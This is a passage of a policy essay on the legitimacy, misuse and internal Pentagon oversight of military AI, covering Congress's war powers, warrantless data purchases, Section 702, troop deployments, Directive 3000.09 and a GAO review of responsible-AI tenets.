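The president's election gives him only the authority of his office. Congress, elected by the same voters, has its own share of authority over the military, which Brooks describes as the power to declare war, raise and support the armed forces, and make rules for them. Winning the presidency therefore doesn't give him Congress's share of the decision, and on funding, his claim to input legitimacy is weaker than that of the members who refused it.

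The case would be harder to judge if Congress had said nothing. Congress had not rejected Maven, for example, when the Pentagon expanded it without a dedicated budget line. Congress can still object later if a president acts while it is silent, but a president who acts after it has refused takes that choice away.

He might also argue that an emergency entitles him to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a debate, prompted by climate change and pandemics, over whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing to respond. A coming attack might meet the first condition, but evidence about a new AI weapon will seldom be robust before anyone has used it in war. A legislature's refusal also does not by itself show that the democratic process is failing to respond.

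Success would not make the president's decision legitimate either. If the system worked and voters re-elected him, that would show only that they liked the result. Every president expects his weapons to work, so if success excused ignoring a refusal, Congress would in practice lose the power to refuse.

### A general who delays an unsafe system

In another hypothetical case, the defense secretary lawfully orders the forces to install a new model within 30 days, the limit Hegseth set in January 2026. Test results convince a general that the model will mistake civilians for fighters, so he invents technical problems to slow the installation. Feaver would call this shirking even if the general's motive was good.

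Nobody elected the general, so his claim to authority has to rest on knowledge. The best version of that claim comes from Raz, who argues that one person has authority over another if the other will better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying than by relying on his own judgement. The secretary already has a reason not to kill civilians. If the general is the better judge of which systems kill civilians, the secretary should apparently defer to him.

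This argument works for the factual question of how often the model makes mistakes, but much less well for the question of how many mistakes are acceptable when the alternative is to fight without the system. The secretary has to weigh the danger to civilians against the danger to his own troops, and skill in testing software doesn't settle that. The general also weakens his case by hiding his reasons, since the secretary can't defer to a warning he never received.

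The general's position would be easier to defend if he put the test results in writing and openly asked for a delay. He would then be giving advice, which is part of his job, and the secretary would have to answer it. The case is harder if the secretary reads the results and repeats the order. In his work on the state, John Simmons distinguishes moral justification from legitimacy. Similarly, the general might be morally justified in refusing even though the decision is not his to make.

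Arthur Applbaum goes further and argues that legitimate authority makes people subject to its power but does not by itself create a duty to obey. On that view, the secretary may dismiss the general, but whether the general was wrong to refuse is a separate question. Neither philosopher's argument justifies inventing technical problems, because by lying the general makes the decision himself while appearing to leave it to the secretary.

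### A secret programme that works

Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI system that reliably finds hidden missile launchers. If the enemy learned that the system existed, they would change how they hide the launchers, and it would stop working. The agency therefore tells only a small circle of people, and voters cannot know about it.

Schmidt and Wood describe a milder case in European finance. The European Stability Mechanism, a fund that lends to eurozone governments in trouble, withholds information about its actions because it fears tipping off the markets and hurting the countries it is trying to help. Its legitimacy depends on good results and on answering to the eurozone's finance ministers. But the fund's existence is public, and outsiders can eventually see whether the countries recover. In the secret programme, the people who run the system also supply most of the evidence that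 it works.

Secrecy is a special difficulty because people can't consent to a programme they have never heard of, and the government can't tell its voters about it without also telling its enemies. A careless president can repair most other defects by going back to Congress or ordering a proper test, but disclosing a secret programme to seek consent would destroy it.

A government that keeps voters uninformed also loses the benefit of their collective judgment, as a result in probability theory called the Condorcet jury theorem shows. Suppose 101 voters choose independently between two options, one of which is correct, and each has a 60% chance of choosing it. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. If secrecy leaves each voter guessing, the majority's chance of being right falls to 50%, however many people vote. Selective disclosure can be even worse than secrecy. If officials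 release only flattering facts and this lowers each voter's chance of choosing correctly to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

Officials often reply that voters would agree if they knew what the officials know. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and Immanuel Kant used a version of it when he asked whether everyone could have consented to a law. Simmons objects that a good argument for a policy is not the same as anyone's agreement to it. Another problem, a practical one, is that the officials who answer on the voters' behalf usually want the programme to continue.

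A government can reduce the difficulty by publishing its rules and keeping its methods secret. For example, it can publish a rule that a person must approve every strike and still hide the sensors, software and targets. Voters can then judge the rule without learning anything that helps an enemy. They are left out entirely only when the government also hides the rule or the programme's existence.

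### Letting a few people watch for everyone

Most democracies try to solve the problem by delegation. Voters can't inspect secret programmes, but they can elect people to inspect them on their behalf. In the United States, congressional committees do much of this work. The public consents to the arrangement rather than to each programme, and an open law can describe that arrangement in full.

Oversight by a parliamentary body that works in secret has advantages. The body can compare an agency's claims with its records and cut off its money. Schmidt and Wood note that it can also ask whether a policy fits citizens' values, which a panel of experts is less suited to judge. Requiring full publicity instead would force a democracy to give up every capability that depends on surprise, while its enemies kept theirs.

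Jean-Jacques Rousseau's objection to the arrangement would be too broad, because he thought nobody could represent another person's will, which would rule out ordinary legislatures as well. Cristina Lafont makes a narrower objection to theories of democracy that would have citizens defer blindly to whoever knows the right answer. She argues that citizens are entitled to a justification addressed to them. In open politics, voters can judge a representative by the reasons she gives and the votes she casts. They can't easily tell a diligent overseer of secret programmes from a lazy one, so by Feaver's reasoning the overseer is another agent whom the principals, in this case the voters, can't monitor.

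Overseers may also lack power or information. The European Central Bank has to explain itself to the European Parliament, but Schmidt and Wood call this thin accountability because the parliament can't impose sanctions. Brooks describes presidents who exploited gaps in the reporting rules, which shows that an overseer with ample powers can still fail if it isn't kept informed.

For years the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the approval of a secret court and the knowledge of the congressional intelligence committees. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. The court and committees, acting as the public's delegates, had tolerated something that Congress as a whole rejected once the public could discuss it. A single case can't show that delegates usually misjudge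 what voters would accept, but it is a reason to doubt that their approval can substitute for consent when a programme affects the voters themselves. Delegation is easier to defend for technical details, and for secrets that the government must disclose after a fixed time, while voters can still punish those responsible.

### What the public believes

Surveys can measure legitimacy only in the sociological sense, and they do so imperfectly. Scharpf warns that what people tell pollsters is only loosely connected to how they behave. With military AI, many respondents also know little about what they are judging. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (September 2026) reported a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, which found that only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the Iran war. The Pentagon had publicly boasted about that use, so secrecy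 can't be the only reason voters are uninformed.

Americans are wary of military AI when pollsters describe how it would be used. In a Quinnipiac phone survey of 1,397 adults in mid-March 2026, a slight majority opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*. The polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults on 6–8 March whether military policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill a target; 73% said yes, 12% said no and 15% were unsure. These results appear in *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026), published by ARI, an advocacy group that favours limits on military AI.

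The two results are consistent if people object less to AI in targeting when a person makes the final decision. But Quinnipiac did not ask about human approval in the same question, so some of its respondents may have imagined a machine acting alone.

Trust in the government is low. In ARI's survey, 26% of respondents had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them or violating Americans' rights, while 61% had little or none. Two months later, YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults about AI in general, and two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure people use it appropriately (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

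*Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (Semafor, 2025) reported a Gallup survey from before the Iran war. Nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, but only 37% thought AI would improve national security. According to Vlădescu (2026), in *Jumătate dintre tineri cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA*, the Reagan Institute's defence survey of 4–12 November 2026 found growing scepticism about military AI and the lowest confidence in the armed forces since the series began.

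Many Americans would also let private companies set limits on how their AI is used. In a February 2026 Morning Consult poll of 1,976 adults for the technology think tank ITIF, 53% said companies should have the right to keep their AI out of uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (*Most Americans say tech companies should be allowed to set AI limits*, 2026). Public support doesn't settle whether a company may impose such limits on an elected government, because that is a question about rights.

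Evidence about the people who would use these systems is thinner. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Practitioners are a broader group than serving officers, so their answers may not show whether a general would accept a secretary's right to overrule him about an AI system.

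## Misuse: unlawful, unauthorized, and lawful but illegitimate uses

Most Americans in ARI's survey had little or no trust in the government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them. People can mean different things by abuse, and each needs different evidence. Misuse here covers use that breaks the law, exceeds the user's authority, or is lawful but illegitimate. A court can decide whether an agency broke a statute, and a supervisor can usually say whether an analyst had permission. Neither can settle whether it was legitimate for an agency to start a lawful programme.

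### Three kinds of misuse

A use that violates the Constitution, a statute or a binding treaty is unlawful, even if the president approved it. Suppose the FBI, without a warrant, orders Google to hand over the location records of everyone at a protest and has a model pick out the organisers. The Supreme Court's recent rulings on phone records make this unlawful.

One borderline case is the FBI searching for an American's messages in data that agencies collected while spying on foreigners. In February 2025 a federal district court held in United States v. Hasbajrami that such a search needs a warrant. It was the first court to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the case went back to the appeals court. CSIS's *Section 702* notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises this kind of spying, has held four times that such a search is not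 a separate event under the Fourth Amendment.

A use is unauthorized if the user goes beyond the authority that a superior or a rule gave him, even if someone else in the government could properly have done the same thing. For example, a logistics officer who has access to Maven for tracking fuel might ask it to propose a target and then send the result to a pilot himself. The strike could have been lawful if his commander had ordered it. It is harder to say whether he exceeds his authority by asking which bridges the enemy's supply trucks depend on, because that is a logistics question whose answer is also a list of targets. General-purpose models will make such cases common, because a user can ask the same model about fuel, bridges or bombs.

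An FBI analyst searched the intelligence data for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Brennan Center, which advocates tighter surveillance law, lists the case among "widespread abuses". The analyst had access to the database and suspected foreign influence on the campaign, but the Justice Department found sufficient grounds for only eight of the search terms. The search was arguably unlawful as well as unauthorized, because the analyst broke rules that a court had approved.

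A use is lawful but illegitimate if no law forbids it but the people who decided on it had no right to. A government that cancels elections and then makes it legal to track its opponents with AI is a clear case. The case is less obvious when a president loses an election to a candidate who promised to ban government purchases of personal data, then buys ten years' worth of it in his last weeks in office. He still has the powers of the office, but he is using them to defeat a choice that voters have just made.

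Misuse also differs from accident. On the published facts, the officers who struck the school in Minab believed they were hitting a military base, so the strike looks like an accident, perhaps a negligent one. It would have been misuse if someone had known about the school and approved the target anyway. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. If a commander learns that his records are years out of date and keeps using them to choose targets without checking them, the next mistaken strike is more than an accident.

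Public opposition doesn't make a use of AI unlawful, unauthorized or illegitimate. A slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac that they opposed AI selecting targets, but a critic who calls the practice misuse still has to identify the law it breaks, the limit on authority it exceeds or the flaw in the decision-maker's right to choose it.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, discuss "misuses and failures" of military AI together, with Israel's Lavender targeting system as one example. Misuse and failure need separate remedies, because more accurate data would help prevent another failure like Minab but would make a system for tracking dissidents more dangerous.

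### Buying data instead of demanding it

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes, one of which was mass domestic surveillance. To see how far the law already prevents such surveillance, suppose a defence intelligence agency buys phone-location and web-browsing data on the open market and has a frontier model profile ten million Americans. The profiles show where each person lives and works, whom they meet, where they worship and what illnesses they read about.

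Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main ways that brokers get phone location data, both tied to how apps make money. Brokers pay the makers of weather, dating or coupon apps to include code that reports the phone's position. They also collect data from the automated auctions for advertising space, in which an app may send a phone's coordinates and advertising number to many possible bidders, and a bidder can keep this information even if it loses. One broker, Venntel, has advertised data from hundreds of millions of devices, and its customers have included the border and immigration agencies.

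Military intelligence has bought such data too. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that its analysts had searched a commercial database for Americans' movements in five investigations over two and a half years, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Intelligence Analysts Use US Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says*. The analysts did not get warrants, though the scale was much smaller than ten million profiles.

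The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant from a judge before they search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a bank or a phone company. It narrowed that rule in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Prosecutors had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used, and the Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over such records.

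On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in Chatrie v. United States, ruling 6–3 that police had conducted a search when they obtained phone location data from Google. The police were investigating a robbery and had made Google identify phones within 150 metres of a credit union. They eventually received two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements, which Google had recorded to within about 20 metres every two minutes, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The government argued that two hours was too short to matter and that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. The Court held that even a short record can reveal private activities and that people don't give up their privacy by using ordinary phone services.

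Neither case involved a purchase, and Resch writes that no court appears to have directly decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data. Rahbar (2022), in *Laundering Data*, explains that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate transactions on the open market, so on this view a spy agency may buy the data if a hedge fund may. *End-Running Warrants* quotes the government's position that Carpenter does not require a warrant for the "purchase or use of commercially available data for intelligence purposes."

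Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, compares government purchases of phone location data to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key instead of asking a judge for a warrant. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that if phone users have not really shared their location with a company, paying the company shouldn't change their rights. That follows naturally from the Court's reasoning about privacy. But the majority described the intrusion as happening when police "demand the information", so the government's lawyers could argue that a purchase is different.

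Laperruque and Ringrose also report that the immigration agency claims to avoid the problem by buying data tied to advertising numbers rather than phone numbers. A capable model makes this a weak defence, because a phone that spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office usually has only one possible owner, and the model can identify that person by comparing the addresses with other records.

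The law on browsing data is less settled. The Chatrie majority mentioned emails, documents, photographs and calendars as private materials, but it did not have to decide whether they need the same protection. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* notes that state courts have disagreed about police requests to identify everyone who searched for a particular term. Colorado's highest court required a warrant in 2023, and Pennsylvania's did not in 2025.

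### FISA and the lapse of Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires a court order for wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States. To get one, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. But buying records from a broker is not this kind of surveillance. The Stored Communications Act stops phone and internet companies from simply giving customer records to the government, but lets them pass many of those records to private buyers, who can resell them. *End-Running Warrants* concludes that warrantless purchases break no existing statute.

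The agency could also add intercepted messages to its profiles. Section 702 of FISA let intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target exchanges messages with an American, the agencies receive the American's messages too and can search for them later.

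Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to extend it, but collection under it has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain in force until they expire. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the surveillance court reportedly approved the latest one-year authorization in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies will generally need a court order for each target.

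Supporters want Congress to restore Section 702 sooner. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds plans to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew it before the newly elected Congress meets in January, because he expects the new Congress to insist on "a very different 702". Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to achieving them. In early December, disputes over the Iran war and its cost put the defence bill itself in doubt, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

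Himes and his colleagues can lawfully vote until their terms end. But if they renew the programme as part of a bill that members can hardly reject, weeks before newly elected representatives take office, the programme will have weaker democratic authorization than a separate vote would provide.

The case for hurrying also looks weak. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. He warned that companies might stop complying, but the Congressional Research Service says the surveillance court can still hold them in contempt if they disobey its orders.

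### Rules the executive writes for itself

In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap Section 702 had left. Presidents already regulate much intelligence work by executive order. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, still sets the basic rules for the intelligence agencies. They may collect only certain categories of information about Americans, including publicly available information, and only under procedures the attorney general has approved.

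The Pentagon's 2016 procedures define "publicly available" to include information that the public can buy. An agency's head or a delegate must still decide whether to allow a collection that raises special concerns because of the volume or sensitivity of the information about Americans. Analysts must have an intelligence purpose, and they may not collect information solely to monitor speech or the exercise of other constitutional rights. Because of the word "solely", a profile compiled during a search for spies could still record someone's political meetings.

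The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions, including one for authorized law enforcement. Recording people's religion and politics is therefore the part of the example most likely to be unlawful already. If the agency left those out and obtained the approvals, it could probably build the other profiles without clearly breaking a law or exceeding its authority, at least until a court rules on purchases.

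Even if an intelligence agency could lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers, it would not follow that it had the right to build a programme on those purchases. Congress has neither approved nor banned them. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. If the agency published its rules and briefed the intelligence committees, any dispute with critics would be over policy and might lead to a lawsuit. If it hid the programme because it expected voters to object, the programme would be illegitimate even if every purchase was lawful.

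### Why AI changes the scale

Governments kept files on their citizens long before AI. In the 1960s and early 1970s, US Army intelligence compiled files on an estimated 100,000 Americans, many of them peaceful protesters, according to the Church Committee, a later Senate inquiry. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge in Laird v. Tatum (1972) because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the surveillance had specifically harmed them.

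The Army needed people to watch meetings, clip newspapers and fill in cards. If an analyst today needs four hours to turn one person's location and browsing records into a profile, ten million profiles would take 40 million hours, or a year's work for 20,000 analysts. At $100,000 each, those analysts would cost $2 billion. If a model produced each profile for ten cents, all ten million would cost $1 million. These figures are assumptions, but even at $10 a profile the agency would spend $100 million.

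Much of the privacy that Americans enjoyed came from the cost of surveillance labour rather than from law. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case about a tracking device that people had expected the police not to record a car's every movement for weeks because they "simply could not". When that labour becomes cheap, rules written for a few investigations start to permit surveillance of the whole population.

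Low-cost profiling can also misidentify people on a large scale. Suppose a model screens ten million people, 100 of whom are foreign agents, and classifies 99% of agents and 99% of innocent people correctly. It will flag 99 agents and about 100,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand people flagged will be an agent, so an investigator who trusts the model because it is "99% accurate" will almost always be investigating the wrong person.

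The data purchases and warrantless searches are documented. Using a frontier model to profile ten million Americans for military intelligence is hypothetical, though EPIC (2026), a privacy group, claims that the government wants to use AI on both broker data and Section 702 data. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that commercial models could also be a source of some personal information, because developers train them on data about civilians. This seems less dangerous than purchased data, which is more current and easier to tie to a particular phone.

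### Troops in American cities

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act does not cover National Guard units under a governor's command. Courts have also generally let the military lend equipment to the police and share information with them, as long as soldiers don't make arrests or otherwise take a direct part in enforcement.

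The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or on his own judgement when unlawful resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He can also act when a state fails to protect its people's constitutional rights. The Act doesn't define an insurrection or set a time limit. In Martin v. Mott (1827), the Supreme Court held, under an earlier militia law, that the president alone judges whether an emergency exists.

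In June 2025 Donald Trump sent about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines to Los Angeles without invoking the Insurrection Act. He took command of the Guard under a narrower statute, which applies when there is a rebellion or when the president cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". Judge Charles Breyer ruled in September 2025 that the deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, because troops had set up security perimeters, blocked traffic and controlled crowds. An appeals court put his order on hold. On Breyer's reading, the operation was unlawful even though the president had authorized it.

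Judge Karin Immergut blocked a similar deployment to Portland that autumn. In Trump v. Illinois, on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to allow one in Chicago while the case continued. The majority thought that "regular forces" probably meant the military. On that reading, the president could call up the Guard under this statute only where he could lawfully use the military to enforce the law, and the government had not shown that he could in Illinois. Trump announced a week later that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. A federal appeals court had let the deployment in Washington continue, because the president has more authority in the capital than in a state.

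The Chicago ruling was provisional and did not limit the Insurrection Act, which Trump threatened to invoke in Minneapolis in January 2026. A president who invoked the Act on a pretext might well win in court, because judges defer to presidents on whether there is an emergency, and his use of force would then be lawful but illegitimate.

AI could let the military take part in policing without putting many soldiers on the street. Maven already merges drone and satellite feeds abroad, and civilian agencies buy location data in the United States. A commander might combine these tools in an American city to identify protesters, predict where they will gather and tell the police whom to stop, though this is conjecture. In a case under the Posse Comitatus Act, his lawyers could describe this as sharing information. Breyer could hear evidence about perimeters and roadblocks because people had seen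 them, but protesters might never learn that a distant military system had picked them out. Laird v. Tatum would also make it difficult for them to sue. Because such a system needs fewer soldiers, it could help someone who wanted to seize power.

### Would tighter limits block legitimate intelligence?

Defenders of the agencies argue that existing law is enough. The troop cases give them some support, since judges reviewed the deployments and the president withdrew the troops. On surveillance, House Intelligence Committee Democrats point out that Congress made more than 50 reforms when it renewed Section 702 in 2024. The FBI's own figures show that its searches for Americans in that data fell about 94%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although they rose slightly in the last year.

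Intelligence officials also say a warrant requirement would endanger national security. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Congress that it would be a mistake to demand a separate warrant for information the government has already collected, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). A warrant requires probable cause, which investigators often lack at the start, such as when an analyst searches for an American company's name to learn whether foreign hackers plan to attack it. CSIS compares such searches to the FBI reading a suspect's tax returns, which the government already holds lawfully.

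The comparison with tax returns is weak, because taxpayers know they are giving information to the government, and people who email a foreign colleague usually don't. But Baker's practical objection is a good reason to allow exceptions for emergencies and for warning likely victims.

A complete ban on buying data would also have drawbacks. It could stop an agency from noticing that a foreign officer's phone keeps appearing outside a naval base, while advertisers could still buy the same records. In 2024 the American government issued an order restricting sales of Americans' bulk personal data to hostile countries, partly because those countries could use it to improve their AI. The order does not limit what American agencies may do with the data.

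The 2024 reforms to Section 702 don't fill this gap either, because they govern searches of intercepted messages, not data from brokers. A rule narrower than a ban would let agencies buy data to look for foreign targets, but require a court order before they search it for a particular American or assemble profiles of Americans in bulk. The agency in the example could hardly get such an order, because it would have to convince a judge that it had grounds to investigate ten million people.

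## Oversight inside the Pentagon

Requiring a court order for bulk profiles would protect Americans only if someone noticed when an agency went ahead without one. In the Pentagon, the people best placed to notice are other employees: the officials who review new weapons, the test office, military lawyers, inspectors general and a small division for "responsible AI".

Oversight is supervision by someone who can get information, judge it against a standard and impose a consequence. It fails if any of these is missing. Suppose a unit lets its drones attack without anyone watching the video. An inspector who can't see the unit's logs won't find out. If he sees the logs but no rule requires anyone to watch, he has no standard to judge the unit by. And if the rule exists but nobody has to act on his report, the unit can carry on as before.

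### Which weapons need a senior review

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The revised version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. If an operator can watch it and step in, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

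The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this before the revision, and Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) found that the new text still does not forbid anyone to develop or deploy such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

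The directive does require senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development begins, the undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the forces receive it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the undersecretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the area and time its commander intended, that operators can understand and deactivate it, and that its makers have tested it realistically.

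Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles or drones, as long as they target objects, not people. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

The senior review is the strongest form of oversight inside the Pentagon, at least on paper, because the reviewers can demand evidence and stop a weapon that fails. But they see only weapons that someone has classified as autonomous, and that classification can depend on how a unit uses a weapon as well as on how it works. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the defence company Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognise and track targets on their own, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack.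 A commander under pressure could drop that step without changing the drone, and the reviewers would know only if someone told them.

The directive's senior review also doesn't apply to Maven, because Maven is not a weapon and a person selects the target. Maven proposes targets, an operator approves one, and a pilot bombs it.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some of its requirements are specific. For example, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its time and location limits must break off the attack or ask the operator for new instructions. But it doesn't define how much judgment is appropriate, who must exercise it, or how long before a strike they must do so.

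Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected, and whether the commander is responsible if they hit the wrong vehicles.

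The American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of human judgment depends on the situation. A ship's gun has seconds to stop a missile, while a drone searching for trucks may have hours. This is a good reason not to set one rule for every weapon, but the Pentagon could still set a minimum level of human judgment for each kind. Without such minimums, two panels could review the same weapon, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the directive.

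In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No public report of a new version had appeared by the autumn, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. This is hard to confirm because the law requires the secretary to tell Congress's defence committees about changes to the directive but not to announce them. The Senate's draft defence bill would write the review process into law.

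The same memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their people use AI. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this puts accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators, which makes the quality of the Pentagon's own supervision more important.

### Testers, lawyers and inspectors general

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The director is a Senate-confirmed civilian with a legal right to the services' test data. A major weapon can't enter full production until the director has reported to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in realistic combat conditions. The director can't veto production, but a bad report gives Congress a reason to withhold money.

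These powers suit missiles better than AI models. Hegseth's 30-day limit for fielding new models leaves little time for realistic tests. A model that the supplier replaces every few months also never enters "full production".

The office is also shrinking. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its former staff, saying some of its work was redundant. The Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress approves the cut, the services will probably do more of the testing themselves, an arrangement Congress wanted to end in 1983.

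Military lawyers have the clearest standard, since the law of war forbids some weapons and attacks. They must review a new weapon before the Pentagon buys it. The deputy secretary can waive senior officials' review of an autonomous weapon, but not the legal review. The lawyers' information, however, can be incomplete or wrong. A lawyer can't tell whether a drone distinguishes soldiers from farmers unless testers have measured it, and a lawyer who checked the Minab target against the same outdated record would have had no reason to object.

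Military lawyers can also advise a commander against a strike, but they can't stop it. A commander who ignores their advice may be prosecuted if the strike proves unlawful. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he didn't want lawyers to be roadblocks. A statute forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but the dismissals may make their successors less willing to object.

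The Pentagon's inspector general has the widest access. He can demand records and audit almost any programme, although the secretary may block an inquiry into intelligence or operational plans if he explains his reasons to Congress. But the inspector general measures conduct against existing rules, so vague rules limit him too, and he cannot punish anyone himself. In December 2025 his office reported that the secretary, Pete Hegseth, had broken Pentagon rules by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone. Although Hegseth could have disciplined a subordinate for this, only the president could discipline him, and Trump kept him on.

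### The Responsible AI Division

The Responsible AI Division, part of the Pentagon's AI office, is supposed to help the services use AI safely, including the many systems that never come before the senior reviewers. Its standard is a set of six tenets that the deputy defense secretary issued in May 2021:

| Tenet | Aim |
|---|---|
| Governance | Clear structures for oversight and accountability, in each service and across the department |
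| Warfighter trust | Training, testing and real-time monitoring, so that users know when to rely on a system |
| Product and acquisition life cycle | Attention to risk from design through purchase to use |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI written into the list of things a system must do |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with allies, companies and universities on shared norms |
| Workforce | Enough people with the right skills |

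In 2022 the Pentagon turned the tenets into 64 tasks. It had not finished 29 of them by April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a study of how the department applies the tenets. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department had reported 378 AI projects by February. Such counts can be incomplete. When GAO examined an earlier inventory in 2022, it found that the Pentagon had left out classified activities, which may most need supervision.

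The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department and asked officials in each about one project. The projects included tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ reported that most of the officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their system's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was fielded. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no requirements matched the tenets in those four cases.

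Ten projects are less than 3% of 378. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, finding four without aligned requirements would be consistent with a true share of about 12% to 74%, or 46 to 279 projects. GAO appears to have chosen the projects rather than drawn them at random, so even that wide range may be wrong. The survey can still show that gaps exist, because at least four projects had requirements that didn't reflect the tenets five years after the Pentagon issued them. The officials were also describing their own work, so they had a reason to make it look good.

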